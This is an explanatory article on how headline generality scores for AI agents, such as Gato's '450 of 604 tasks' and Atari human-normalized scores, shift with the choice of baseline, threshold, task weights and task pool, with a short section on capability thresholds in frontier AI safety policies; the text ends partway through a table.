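# How headline generality scores for AI agents depend on normalization and task sampling

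## What a generality score is made of

A generality score is a single number that summarizes how well an artificial intelligence (AI) system performs across many tasks, such as video games, robot movements, exam questions or paid office work. Researchers use these scores to compare systems, and developers cite them when they call a system general, meaning that it can do many different kinds of tasks. For example, Reed, Żołna and colleagues (2022) reported in *A Generalist Agent* that their agent Gato scored above half of an expert's level on more than 450 of 604 tasks. An agent here is a system that takes a series of actions, such as pressing the buttons of a game or moving a robot arm.

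A generality score is what statisticians call a composite index, a single number that combines several separate indicators, as the Human Development Index combines health, schooling and income. The arithmetic is simple. Most of the problems come from decisions people make beforehand, which a reader cannot recover from the final number alone.

### A common scale

Raw scores come in units that do not mix. Nobody can sensibly add points in a game to metres walked by a simulated robot. Evaluators therefore measure each raw score against two baselines, which are reference performances on the same task. The lower baseline is often a player that acts at random, and the upper one is often a person or an expert program. The normalized score, written *z*, is the agent's position between them:

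*z* = (agent − lower baseline) / (upper baseline − lower baseline)

If random play earns 100 points in a game and an expert earns 1,100, an agent with 600 points has *z* = 0.5. *z* can also fall outside the range from 0 to 1. An agent with 1,600 points has *z* = 1.5, and one that does worse than random play has a negative *z*.

The same value of *z* can describe very different achievements. In Atari research, 0 usually stands for a random agent and 1 for an average human (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2021, *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*). For Gato, 1 stood for the expert on each task. A score of 50% therefore means halfway to an average human on the first scale but halfway to an expert on Gato's.

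The formula is also linear, so a step from 0.1 to 0.2 adds as much as a step from 0.9 to 1.0, even in a game where the last tenth takes most of the practice. When the two baselines are close together, the denominator is small, and modest differences in raw score become huge differences in *z*. A related problem arose on Procgen, a set of 16 games for testing how well agents generalize. Researchers had been reporting scores relative to PPO, an older algorithm that most of the newer ones build on. Agarwal and colleagues found that the average of these scores depended heavily on a small fraction of the games, and they recommended rescaling between the estimated minimum and maximum score of each game.

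### The count, the curve and the mean

Once every task is on one scale, there are several ways to summarize the scores. The threshold count is the total weight of the tasks on which the score *z* is at or above a threshold *t*, where the task weights add up to 1. With equal weights, this is the share of tasks that reach the threshold, and people often report it as a number of tasks, as with Gato.

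A performance profile plots this same share as a curve over every possible bar. The curve starts high, because almost any agent clears a very low bar, and can only fall as the bar rises. The idea comes from testing optimization software. In *Benchmarking Optimization Software with Performance Profiles*, Dolan and Moré plotted the share of problems on which a solver came within a given factor of the best solver. They showed that changing the result on one of *n* problems moves the curve by at most 1/*n*. Agarwal and colleagues adapted the profile for reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards.

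Their method can give a different result from the Gato count when an agent's scores vary between attempts at the same task. Suppose an agent scores 1 on half of its attempts at a task and 0 on the rest, and the threshold is 0.5. Reed and colleagues averaged the scores from 50 attempts per task before applying a threshold. Under that method, the agent averages 0.5 and gets credit for the whole task. Agarwal and colleagues recommend counting the individual attempts that meet the threshold, which gives the agent credit for half a task.

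A threshold count is one point on the performance profile, while the mean normalized score depends on the whole curve. When no score is negative, the mean equals the area under the curve. Each task can be drawn as a horizontal bar that starts at zero, with length equal to its score *z* and thickness equal to its weight. If the bars are stacked with the longest at the bottom, the outline of the stack is the performance profile, and its area is the sum of weight times score, which is the mean. If some scores are negative, the mean is less than the area, because negative scores lower the mean without reducing the area to the right of zero. Other summaries use other parts of the curve. The interquartile mean, for example, averages the middle half of the scores.

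If each task is attempted once and can only pass or fail, the profile is flat between 0 and 1, and the count and the mean coincide. The score still depends on a choice of bar, but that choice is now part of the rule that decides whether an attempt passes.

### An invented example

Take two imaginary agents and five imaginary tasks with equal weights. The scores below are made up.

| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 | Task 5 | Mean |
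|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Agent B | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.6 |

At a bar of 0.5, agent A leads by 3 tasks to 2. At 0.8 agent B leads by 2 to 0, and at 0.3 B leads by 5 to 3. The two profiles, written out as numbers of tasks, look like this:

| Bar | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| From 0 to 0.1 | 5 | 5 |
| Above 0.1, up to 0.4 | 3 | 5 |
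| Above 0.4, up to 0.6 | 3 | 2 |
| Above 0.6, up to 0.9 | 0 | 2 |
| Above 0.9 | 0 | 0 |

So A is ahead only if the bar is between 0.4 and 0.6, a range that includes the natural-looking choice of 0.5. The area under each curve equals the mean. A's curve has height 1 over a width of 0.1 and height 0.6 over a further 0.5, so its area is 0.1 + 0.3 = 0.4. B's area is 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6.

Crossings like this are common in real data. Agarwal and colleagues report that on benchmarks with many tasks, one profile rarely lies above another at every bar, so the choice of bar can reverse the ranking. When they compared the Atari agents IQN and Rainbow, IQN looked better at bars above twice the human score and worse at lower bars.

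If a stronger expert doubles the gap between the lower baseline and the expert on every task, all scores halve, even though the agents play exactly as before. Agent A now scores 0.3 on its best tasks and agent B scores 0.45, so at a bar of 0.5 both have a count of zero. The headline changes from "three tasks out of five at half of expert level" to "none".

The means fall to 0.2 and 0.3. B still leads on that measure, but only because the gap between the expert and the lower baseline grew by the same factor on every task. If only the expert on task 3 had changed from the original setup, to a weaker one whose lead over the lower baseline was a tenth as large, A would score 6 on that task and B would score 4. The means would then be 1.48 and 1.32, putting A ahead. Choosing an expert therefore also weights the tasks, whether or not the evaluator thinks of it that way.

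A generality score depends on four choices: the baseline, the threshold, the weights and the task pool, which is the set of tasks the evaluator includes. The last two are hard to separate. On the original scores, A overtakes B on the mean once task 3 carries more than 60% of the weight, and few evaluators would openly defend such a lopsided scheme. But A also leads under equal weights if the evaluator adds six near-copies of task 3 to the pool, because seven of the eleven tasks, or 64%, are then versions of it. "Equal weights" means equal weight per task, so the total weight on each kind of task depends on how many the pool contains, and that depends on who built the pool and what was easy to collect.

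### Two kinds of uncertainty

Scores are also uncertain, in two separate ways, and evaluators often report only one of them.

The first source of uncertainty is chance in the runs. An agent trained or tested again on the same tasks will not score exactly the same. Agarwal and colleagues studied this by running five algorithms 100 times each on 26 Atari games, then drawing subsets as small as those researchers usually publish. Most published results on that benchmark rested on 3 or 5 runs. They estimate that measuring the median score precisely would take closer to 50 to 100, which few projects can manage. The error bars they propose come from resampling the runs within each game while keeping the same 26 games, so they show how far the result might move if someone repeated the experiment on those games, but not how it might change on a different 26.

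That is the second kind, uncertainty about which tasks got into the pool. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, put both kinds into one formula. For a score averaged over *N* problems with *R* runs on each,

variance of the score = (variance between problems + variance within a problem / *R*) / *N*

Adding problems shrinks every term, but adding runs per problem shrinks only the second. One test of how large the terms are in practice gave 16 language models 99 recent programming problems, with five runs per problem under each of two prompts. Even unlimited runs would have narrowed the confidence interval, the range of plausible values around a score, by only 14% for the median model and 23% at most. Doubling the number of problems would narrow it by about 29%, because the width is inversely proportional to the square root of that number. Extra runs would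 help less because the models were fairly consistent, either passing all five runs or failing all five on about 80% of the problems. When the intervals accounted for the choice of problems, 12 of the 15 neighbouring pairs on the leaderboard were too close to separate. These figures come from one benchmark and one fairly low setting for randomness in the models' output, and extra runs would help more where results vary more between runs.

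Someone who cares only about those 99 problems can drop the first term, and repeated runs are then enough to measure the score precisely. *New Report* (2026), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the fixed set of questions, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on the wider population of similar questions. The intervals are wider for generalized accuracy, and two models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy without differing significantly in generalized accuracy. *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era*, a 2026 survey, advises evaluators to resample whatever varies, using repeated outputs on one task to measure chance variation between runs and new games or projects to support any broader conclusion.

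A claim of generality is nearly always about the wider population of tasks. Even if all ten scores in the invented example were exact, so that repeating the runs would not change them, having only five tasks would leave the comparison uncertain. B beats A by 0.3 on four tasks and loses by 0.2 on one, so its average lead is 0.2. The standard error, the typical size of the error from having only five tasks, is 0.1. The conventional 95% interval for a sample this small runs from about −0.08 to 0.48, which includes zero. A's advantage at the 0.5 threshold is even less certain because it depends on task 3 alone.

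Even this estimate is generous, because it treats the tasks as random draws from a population. Zhou and colleagues concede that their tasks were simply the most recent problems on one website. Random sampling is even harder to justify for "tasks in general", because there is no list to draw from. An interval can account for more tasks of the kinds already in the pool, but not for kinds that nobody thought to include.

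### When a score sets off safety measures

Scoring errors have more serious consequences at capability thresholds than on leaderboards, where a wrong ranking is mostly an embarrassment. A capability threshold is a level of AI ability at which a developer or regulator requires further testing or safeguards. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung argue in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) that risk thresholds, which limit risk directly, are more principled but harder to evaluate reliably. They therefore recommend that companies use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on the capability thresholds. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by the evaluation group METR, found that nine of the twelve companies with published safety policies had capability thresholds by December 2025. The most common ones concern particular dangers, such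 as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, rather than general ability.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside inspection of AI companies, describes two kinds of error that can occur at such a line. A false positive places a heavier burden on a system than its real risk justifies, which wastes money and may keep useful products off the market. In a false negative, a dangerous system gets too little scrutiny, and people are exposed to harm that the rule was meant to prevent.

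Suppose a regulator required safeguards for any agent that reaches half of expert level on three of the five invented tasks. The rule would cover Agent A if expert level were set by the first expert, but not if it were set by the stronger one. It would not cover Agent B in either case, although Agent B has the higher mean and comes close to the first expert on two tasks. If those two tasks were the dangerous ones, the rule would miss an agent it was meant to cover. *Frontier AI Auditing* raises the same concern about systems that do poorly on general benchmarks but are dangerous in one area, and suggests adding separate thresholds for specific risks.

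Outsiders often cannot check whether a model has crossed a safety threshold. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) points out that companies' thresholds differ substantially and that many depend on private tests. The companies may not know either. When Anthropic (2026) announced the third version of its safety policy, it admitted that levels it had set in advance proved "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests were not enough to show that the risk was high. It applied the safeguards as a precaution, but found that its uncertainty weakened its case for asking other companies and governments to act.

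## Gato: 450 of 604 tasks above half the expert's score

DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, presented Gato on 12 May 2022. Gato is a single neural network that could play Atari games, caption photographs, hold a basic conversation and stack blocks with a real robot arm. It uses the transformer design that also underlies language models, and has about 1.2 billion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. Reed and colleagues kept it small so that it would run fast enough to control a robot in real time. Gato is small and old by the standards of 2026, but its headline score is still worth examining because the paper reports enough figures for a reader to break the score down.

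Gato learned control tasks, such as playing a game, navigating a maze or moving a simulated robot, by imitation. For each task, the team recorded the actions of a specialist program that could already do it, usually one trained by reinforcement learning. Gato learned from these recordings to predict the specialist's next action, much as a language model learns to predict the next word, and did not practice in the environments itself.

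### Who the expert was

A score of 100% on Gato's scale means matching the expert for that task. The expert is always a specialist program, not a person, and Gato was trained on recordings of it performing the task.

The paper defines the expert's return as the specialist's highest average return over any window of consecutive recorded episodes. Picking the highest of many averages favours lucky stretches, so the expert's return is probably slightly above the specialist's usual level. The window's size is unclear because the text gives it as 10% of the episodes or "a minimum of 1000", but the accompanying formula makes 1,000 the maximum. BabyAI, a set of instruction-following tasks in a grid world, has 100,000 recorded episodes per level, so its window would be 10,000 episodes according to the text and 1,000 according to the formula.

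The paper gives this definition of the expert's return when explaining how the training data were filtered, and the same figure presumably marks 100% on the scoring scale. The filter kept only training episodes that reached at least 80% of the expert's return, whereas the headline count includes any task on which Gato scored above 50%. By default, Gato was also prompted with the opening of a successful demonstration before each test, because it had no other label identifying the task.

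The experts varied in skill. BabyAI's expert was a built-in bot that could see information hidden from ordinary players. The expert for DeepMind Lab, a first-person 3D world, had trained on only 18 levels, but the team also recorded it on 237 others. On those 237 levels, a score of 100% therefore means matching a program that had never trained on them.

On 7 of 51 Atari games, the expert was worse than the average human, so Gato could have copied it perfectly and still played worse than the average human. On many other games the expert was far better than people, so the same Gato score was a much smaller percentage of the expert's score than of the average human's. Gato matched or beat the average human on 23 games, and scored more than twice the human level on 11 of them, but its average on Atari was 30.9% of the expert's score. A second agent with the same architecture, trained on Atari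 alone, beat the average human on 44 games, every game where the expert did.

### Moving the bar

The paper gives an overall count only for the 50% threshold, but for three environments its text also gives the number of tasks that passed higher thresholds.

| Environment | Tasks | Above 50% | Above 80% | Above 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-World (simulated robot arm) | 45 | 44 | 35 | 3 |
| DM Control Suite (simulated bodies) | 30 | 21 | 18 | not given |
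| BabyAI | 46 | 46 | 43 | not given |

Gato passes 98%, 78% or 7% of the Meta-World tasks, depending on what share of the expert's score counts as a pass. On the DM Control Suite, choosing 50% or 80% makes little difference, because Gato reaches 80% on most of the tasks where it reaches 50%.

The Meta-World figures are also odd. Reed and colleagues report an average score of 87.0%. If every task were at the top of its band, with the three best at 100%, the next 32 at 90%, nine at 80% and the last at 50%, the average would be 87.8%, only 0.8 points higher. So unless Gato far exceeded the experts on the best three tasks, or one of the published figures is wrong, it must have scored just under 90% on nearly all of those 32 tasks. In that case, a threshold of 88% might have given a count in the thirties instead of 3.

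### 604 tasks or 596

The denominator of 604 also seems to include eight datasets for which there was no expert, random player or score. The paper's table of training data lists 596 control tasks and, separately, eight collections of text and images, such as web pages and captioned photographs, for a total of 604. The paper does not confirm that this is how the number was reached, but no other combination in the table gives the total as neatly. One of the 596 tasks also uses a real robot, although the count is supposed to cover simulated tasks.

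Taking "over 450" as 450, the share is 74.5% of 604 or 75.5% of 596, so the choice of total matters little. But the difference between the two totals suggests that the denominator is a list of the tasks Gato trained on. The score measures how well one network reproduced hundreds of skills after seeing examples of each. A reader who hears "general" may instead expect competence at tasks the system has not seen.

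### The weight of DeepMind Lab

Each task counts equally, so DeepMind Lab, which contributes 254 of the 596 tasks, carries 43% of the weight. Its levels are also unusually alike. According to the paper, the 237 handcrafted levels use almost the same map and differ mainly in appearance, such as wall colour and lighting, although their designers meant them to test varied skills such as climbing stairs or using tools.

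Gato did very well there. The paper's appendix gives average scores for 12 environments, which together hold 542 of the control tasks:

| Environment | Tasks | Average score (% of expert) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepMind Lab | 254 | 91.4 |
| Atari | 51 | 30.9 |
| BabyAI | 46 | 93.2 |
| Meta-World | 45 | 87.0 |
| Modular RL (walking bodies) | 38 | 62.9 |
| DM Control Suite, given exact positions | 30 | 63.6 |
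| DM Control Suite, given only images | 28 | 26.3 |
| Atari Extended | 28 | 57.8 |
| Procgen | 16 | 60.8 |
| DM Manipulation Playground | 4 | 83.8 |
| Sokoban (a box-pushing puzzle) | 1 | 68.0 |
| Block stacking, simulated | 1 | 58.0 |

The average over these environments is 75.8% if each task counts equally and 65.3% if each environment does. Without DeepMind Lab, the average by task is 62.0%. *Generalizability of Large Language Model-Based Agents* (2025), a survey, describes the same effect in a web agent that scored 43.1% overall, with 61.3% on forum tasks and 14.6% on content management. The survey recommends reporting the standard deviation across categories alongside the overall score. For Gato's 12 environments, the standard deviation would be about 21 points.

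The headline count shifts in a similar way. If Gato passed all 254 DeepMind Lab levels, it passed only 196 of the other 342 tasks, or 57%. It may have failed some levels, but its 91.4% average on them means it passed at least 211, assuming no level scored above 100%. Its pass rate on the other tasks was therefore between 57% and 70%.

Gato passed 111 of the 121 tasks in BabyAI, Meta-World and the standard DM Control Suite. Removing these too leaves a more telling group of 221 tasks, including all the Atari games, Procgen and the control tasks in which the agent sees only images. Gato passed between 85 and 128 of these, or 38% to 58%, compared with about 75% of all 604 tasks.

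Reed and colleagues counted by task for their headline result, but for their scaling figure, which compares networks of three sizes, they averaged the scores within each environment and then across environments. This second method also has a drawback, because it gives Sokoban, a single puzzle, as much weight as DeepMind Lab's 254 levels. Neither method is plainly right, and the average score differs by about ten points between them.

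### How many tasks is that, really?

The table lists 16 environments, but by one measure the pool is as concentrated as one with about 4.6 environments of equal size. This figure is the square of the total number of tasks divided by the sum of the squares of the task counts for each environment, or 596² / 76,798. Treating the four versions of the DM Control Suite as one environment, and likewise the two versions each of Atari and block stacking, lowers it to 4.0.

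This matters for anyone who wants to generalize from the score. If the 596 tasks were independent draws from some larger population, the 95% margin of error on 75.5% would be

1.96 × √(0.755 × 0.245 / 596) ≈ 3.5 percentage points

Tasks from one environment are not independent, however. An agent that copes with one level of DeepMind Lab will probably cope with the next, so the second level adds less information than the first. Survey statisticians meet the same problem when they interview several people from one household. They correct for it with the design effect, the factor by which clustering inflates the variance:

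design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*

Here *ρ* is the correlation between results within an environment. When environments differ in size, *m* is the sum of their squared sizes divided by the total number of tasks. That is 76,798 / 596, or about 129. If *ρ* is 0.2, the design effect is about 27. The margin grows by the square root of the design effect, from 3.5 points to about 18, and the 596 tasks give about as much information as 22 independent ones.

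The correlation of 0.2 is an assumption, because estimating it would require a result for every task and the paper gives only a few. Even a correlation of 0.05 would give a margin of about 9 points, more than double the naive margin, and 0.5 would give about 28. The formula is also only a rough guide here, because one environment holds 43% of the tasks.

None of this affects the claim that Gato passed 450 of these particular tasks. The only uncertainty in that count comes from chance in the 50 runs per task and in training. According to the paper's model card, a standard summary of a system's uses and limits, training several full models was too expensive, but the team saw no statistically significant variation between different models on subsets of the tasks.

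### Four tasks kept out of training

The paper includes a small test on four tasks withheld from training: swinging up a pole on a cart, a Meta-World assembly task, collecting apples in the right order in DeepMind Lab, and the Atari game Boxing. The team had hoped Gato could learn a new task from a demonstration in its prompt. But the network could attend to only 1,024 tokens (the small units into which it breaks all its inputs) at a time, which sometimes covers just a few moments of play when the inputs include images. In early trials, prompting Gato in new environments did not significantly improve its performance.

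The team fine-tuned the network on between 1 and 1,000 demonstrations of the new task. To find out which earlier training helped, they compared smaller versions, with 364 million parameters, that had been pretrained on all the data, only data from the same environment as the new task, only text and images, or nothing.

On the pole and assembly tasks, pretraining on all the data worked best and pretraining on data from the same environment came second, with a smaller gap on assembly. Pretraining on only text and images didn't help on the pole task and hurt performance on assembly. On the apple task, DeepMind Lab data alone was enough to approach the maximum reward, so adding the other environments made no visible difference, although text and images did help a network that had seen no control data. On Boxing, a network trained from scratch seemed to do better than any of the pretrained ones.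 The team suspected that the game's images were too unlike the rest of the data.

Broad training clearly helped on two of the four tasks. The results slightly overstate every variant's performance, because the team checked each network every 100 training steps and reported its best smoothed score. They aren't comparable to the 450 figure, since they measure performance after extra training on the task itself.

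A separate robot experiment was more encouraging. Gato's training data included only examples of red blocks being stacked on blue ones. After fine-tuning on 500 human-guided demonstrations, plus some simulated ones, it stacked blue on green in 60% of attempts, compared with 0.5% for a network trained from scratch on the blue-on-green data.

### What readers made of it

Press coverage soon dropped the qualifications from Gato's headline result. Malay Mail (2022) reported that on 450 of the 604 tasks Gato "outperforms an expert in more than half of cases", which mistakes a fraction of the expert's score for a win rate. ActuIA's *Focus on Gato, DeepMind's general-purpose agent capable of performing over 600 tasks* went further and claimed that Gato beat human experts on 450 tasks. Both are wrong, but the mistake is understandable because "expert" usually means a person and "above a 50% threshold"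 sounds like winning more often than not.

Opinion on AI forums split over what the count showed. Some readers saw an early form of general intelligence and were struck that one network could hold hundreds of skills without their interfering with each other. A sceptical machine-learning practitioner replied that Gato did little more than store skills that other programs had learned, and compared it to a cloud folder of specialists with a script to pick the right one. Another commenter objected that the specialists are not always available, since they might be people, slow search programs, or agents that somebody deleted after recording them. The sceptic's point seems stronger for the count of 450 tasks, because a folder of specialists would have passed every task by construction. It is weaker for the robot experiment, where the network did something its original training data had not shown.

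The count suits the claim that one network could hold many skills at once, because it directly measures how many tasks Gato performs above a modest bar. A few extreme results also cannot distort it much. The paper includes the full performance profile, coloured by environment, which shows how the total falls as the bar rises and how much of it comes from DeepMind Lab. On the announcement page, Reed and colleagues showed this chart and left out the figure of 450.

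### JAT and the agents that followed

DeepMind did not release the raw expert scores, so outsiders could not easily check these scores or build on them. *From Multimodal LLMs to Generalist Embodied Agents* (2024), which introduced a later generalist agent, could not compare its Procgen results with Gato's for this reason. A standard scale would not have settled the comparison either. As *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?* (2026) explains, zero on Procgen's usual scale is the score of an agent trained without seeing the screen, which typically does better than random play. On the test levels of the game CoinRun in easy mode, random play scores −0.34 on that scale. An agent that scores zero would score about 25% if zero were instead set at random play, as it was for Gato.

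The nearest thing to an open replication came from Gallouédec, Beeching and colleagues (2024), in *Jack of All Trades, Master of Some, a Multi-Purpose Transformer Agent*. Their agent, JAT, is about a sixth of Gato's size, and they released the code, the data and the expert programs. They reported an interquartile mean of 65.8% of expert level. They also calculated plain averages to compare with Gato's:

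| Environment | JAT, interquartile mean | JAT, plain average | Gato, plain average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atari | 14.1% | 31.1% | 30.9% |
| BabyAI | 99.0% | 86.2% | 93.2% |
| Meta-World | 65.5% | 62.8% | 87.0% |

Gallouédec and colleagues warn that the comparison needs great caution, since they had to use their own experts and estimate the random scores. They still describe JAT as outperforming Gato on Atari, by 0.2 points. That lead is too small to mean anything, and the normalized scores in their table of Atari games average only about 25%. The choice of summary has a much larger effect, since it more than halves JAT's score on Atari and raises its score on BabyAI by 13 points.

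The public tables also show how much normalized scores depend on the expert. JAT beat the average human on 21 of 57 Atari games, but reached half of its expert's score on only 12. In Asterix, the expert averaged about 3,700 points and JAT 800, which gives JAT a normalized score of 17%. R2D2, a stronger agent, reached 999,153, according to the paper. Normalized against R2D2's score, JAT would have scored 0.06%. In Bowling the expert did worse than random play, and in Venture both scored zero, so the paper gives no normalized score for either game. In Pitfall, JAT got 98% with a final score below zero, because its expert also finished below zero and random play lost far more points.

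The most extreme case is a Meta-World task in which a robot arm takes an object apart. Random actions earned 40.3 points on average and JAT's expert earned 42.8, so the scale from 0 to 100% was only 2.5 points wide, less than the variation between one attempt and the next. *Vintix* (2025), which introduced another generalist agent, used an expert that earned 527.3 on the same task, and the new agent matched it. On JAT's scale, that performance would be about 19,500%. One such score would make a mean over Meta-World's 50 tasks worthless, whereas a threshold count would record one more pass. The count is clearly the better summary here, although whether JAT's own agent passed or failed at 50% on that task would still have been close to random.

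Better experts can also make a new agent look worse. Polubarov, Lyubaykin and colleagues (2026), in *Vintix II*, say that their improved Meta-World experts lowered their normalized scores relative to those of an older agent, REGENT. They kept the comparison, arguing that they were measuring how closely an agent matches its teacher. They scored each of ten domains separately instead of giving one total, and held out 46 tasks from training, compared with Gato's four. Given expert demonstrations but no further training, the agent scored between 78% and 102% of expert level on the unseen tasks in four of the domains, which include driving and heating control. Success on unseen tasks is much closer to what most people would mean by generality, although a new task in a familiar domain is still a fairly easy test.

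*Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (October 2026), a benchmark for agents that can call on specialist models, still scores agents between two baselines, with 0 set at a language model working alone and 1 at the specialist. In one test condition, general-purpose models have overtaken the specialist, so it is weaker than the language model and the agent should ignore it. The gap between the baselines is then negative, as it was in Bowling, and an agent that improved on the language model would get a negative score.

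## Atari games: which human, which average, which games

For roughly a decade, games for the Atari 2600, a home console from 1977, were the usual test of whether a learning agent was general. In that time researchers tried many ways of turning dozens of game scores into one number. The agents are old but still useful because their developers published raw scores for every game, so anyone can recompute a headline figure with a different human baseline, a different average or different games.

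Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues (2012) released the software that started Atari benchmarking in *The Arcade Learning Environment*. It lets a program see the screen, move a simulated joystick and collect points. To choose their games, they began with the 381 on a Wikipedia list and kept the 123 that had their own page, offered a single-player mode, ran on the emulator and were neither prototypes nor adult-themed. They drew 50 of these at random for testing and kept five other games for tuning the agents. Task pools are rarely this close to a random sample, although the draw covered only games famous enough to have a Wikipedia page. Separating the tuning and test games also revealed that one method, DISCO, did reasonably well on the former and much worse on the latter.

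The same paper compares three ways of putting scores on a common scale. The first measures each score as a multiple of random play. This works badly in Freeway, where random play earns almost nothing, so ordinary scores of 10 to 20 turn into thousands. The second, which is safer, uses the range covered by 37 simple players, such as one that repeats a single joystick action for the whole game. The third uses the range covered by the competing agents, which keeps every score between 0 and 1 but always gives the best agent a 1, however badly it plays. For example, the agent BASS got 1.0 on Venture, though no agent came close to a human on that game.

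Averaging normalized scores caused problems from the start. In Zaxxon, the best of the simple players scored 2 points and an agent called LSH scored 3,365, so LSH's normalized score for that game was over 1,000. LSH's average over all games was far higher than its rivals', but it did significantly better than BASS on only 17 games and significantly worse on 36. Bellemare and colleagues thought the full distribution of scores, also called the performance profile, represented an agent more accurately.

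### Which human

The human in that first paper was a beginner who had never played an Atari 2600 game. On Seaquest, the beginner averaged 156 points, random play averaged 108, and the best learning agent averaged 665. On a scale where random play is 0% and the beginner is 100%, the agent scored about 1,160%.

DeepMind compared its deep Q-network (DQN), which learned to play from only the screen image and the score, with a much better player, a professional human games tester. *From Pixels to Actions* (Kumaran and Hassabis, 2015) reported that DQN performed above 75% of the tester's level on more than half of 49 games, but gave no reason for choosing 75%. The tester scored 42,055 on Seaquest, and the learning agent from 2012 would get about 1.3% on that scale. It would get 0.06% on a scale based on the world record of 999,999. Playing conditions differed between the papers, so these percentages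 are rough, but the differences don't explain a gap that large.

The tester's scores became the standard upper baseline, but papers describe the tester differently. Agarwal and colleagues call this player an average human. *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde, 2019) describes the same scores as a beginner's. Claims that an agent beat a professional, an average person or a beginner may therefore all refer to the same scores.

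Toromanoff and colleagues argued that beating the tester did not make an agent superhuman, and they replaced the tester's scores with world records, which they found for 58 of 61 games. If the tester's score is 100%, the median world record is about 4,400% and the mean is about 99,300%. The table below uses both baselines to normalize scores on four games for Rainbow, an agent that combined six improvements to DQN. The baselines come from Toromanoff and colleagues, and Rainbow's scores come from *A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari* (Fan, 2021).

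| Game | Random | Tester | Record | Rainbow | Rainbow, tester = 100% | Rainbow, record = 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video Pinball | 15,721 | 17,668 | 89,218,328 | 533,937 | 26,617% | 0.6% |
| Breakout | 1.5 | 30.5 | 864 | 417.5 | 1,434% | 48% |
| Star Gunner | 631 | 10,250 | 77,400 | 127,029 | 1,314% | 165% |
| Private Eye | 34 | 69,571 | 101,800 | 4,234 | 6.0% | 4.1% |

For example, Rainbow's Star Gunner score is (127,029 − 631) / (10,250 − 631) = 13.14 when normalized by the tester's score, and 1.65 when normalized by the record instead. Rainbow looks superhuman on three of these games when compared with the tester, and on one when compared with the record.

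The tester was also much better at some games than others, getting 68% of the way from random play to the record in Private Eye but only 0.002% in Video Pinball. Such a small gain over random play gives Video Pinball a lot of weight in any average on the tester's scale.

Rainbow beat the human tester on 40 of the 54 games for which both baselines and a Rainbow score are available, and beat the human record on 3. Toromanoff and colleagues, using Rainbow's original results, count 2 records. With either count, switching the baseline from the tester to the record reduces the share of games where Rainbow beats the human score from about three-quarters to about one in twenty.

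Fan extended the records to the 57 games that most later papers use and found that at least 35 of the records still stood. GDI had broken the most, 22 according to *Generalized Data Distribution Iteration* (Fan and Xiao, 2022). Fan helped build GDI, and the record baseline happens to favor it. GDI beats the tester on 50 of the 57 games, while Agent57, a DeepMind agent from 2020, beats the tester on all of them.

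World records are hard to compare with agents' scores. A record is the best single result from an unknown number of attempts, and each game's record may belong to a different specialist, whereas an agent's score is one system's average over many attempts. The tester is much closer to an ordinary player, averaging 13% of the record across the games in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023). Records are a suitable baseline for a claim that no human can match an agent. A typical person is a better baseline for a claim that an agent plays about as well as people do. ARC-AGI-3, a 2026 benchmark built from new games, uses the median human. Gato's Atari percentages used expert programs as the baseline instead of humans.

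### How long a game lasts

Comparisons with records also depend on how long the agent may play. In an easy game such as Atlantis, a good agent never dies, so its score grows in proportion to playing time and is about six times as high after 30 minutes as after five. Researchers have used both 5-minute and 30-minute limits, whereas people set the records over several hours of play.

Toromanoff and colleagues ran Rainbow and their own improved version, Rainbow-IQN, under three limits and measured both against the records:

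| Time limit | Rainbow: median | Rainbow: mean | Rainbow: records beaten | Rainbow-IQN: median | Rainbow-IQN: mean | Rainbow-IQN: records beaten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 2.35% | 14.86% | 0 | 2.61% | 17.62% | 0 |
| 30 minutes | 2.61% | 17.09% | 1 | 2.81% | 20.18% | 1 |
| None | 2.83% | 24.54% | 3 | 3.13% | 30.89% | 4 |

Removing the time limit hardly changes the medians, because most games end long before it, but it raises the means by more than half. Without a limit, Rainbow-IQN was still playing and scoring after 100 hours in Atlantis, Defender and Asteroids, so Toromanoff and colleagues gave it a score of 200% of the record for each. Those three games account for 10.3 points of its 30.89% mean. If they had chosen 1,000%, the mean would have been about 72%.

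Fan prefers to keep the 30-minute limit, partly because it rewards agents that score quickly and partly because some games, such as Kangaroo, never end if an agent runs in circles. Toromanoff and colleagues addressed the second problem by stopping any game after five minutes without points, but an agent that keeps collecting the same small bonus would not trigger this rule. But the human records come from much longer sessions than Fan's limit allows, so a fair 30-minute test would need human scores set in 30 minutes.

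Other evaluation rules matter as much. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) showed that researchers' evaluation methods had diverged widely. One remedy it proposed was to have the console repeat the agent's previous action at random, because an Atari game otherwise unfolds the same way every time and an agent can succeed by memorizing a sequence of moves. When Toromanoff and colleagues retested Rainbow under these stricter rules, its median score fell from 4.20% of the record to 2.61%. That drop is nearly as large as the whole improvement from DQN to Rainbow, which they put at 1.8 points.

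### Which average

Puigdomènech Badia, Piot and colleagues (2020), in *Agent57*, preferred a capped score, which treats anything above the tester as 100% and anything below random play as zero:

capped score = max(min(*z*, 1), 0)

They argued that this measures general performance better because it emphasizes games where an agent is still worse than the human. Their comparison of six agents on 57 games, all measured against the tester, shows how much the ranking depends on the choice of measure.

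| Agent | Mean | Median | Capped mean | Games above tester |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuZero | 5,662% | 2,382% | 89.9% | 51 |
| R2D2 (bandit) | 5,462% | 2,358% | 96.9% | 54 |
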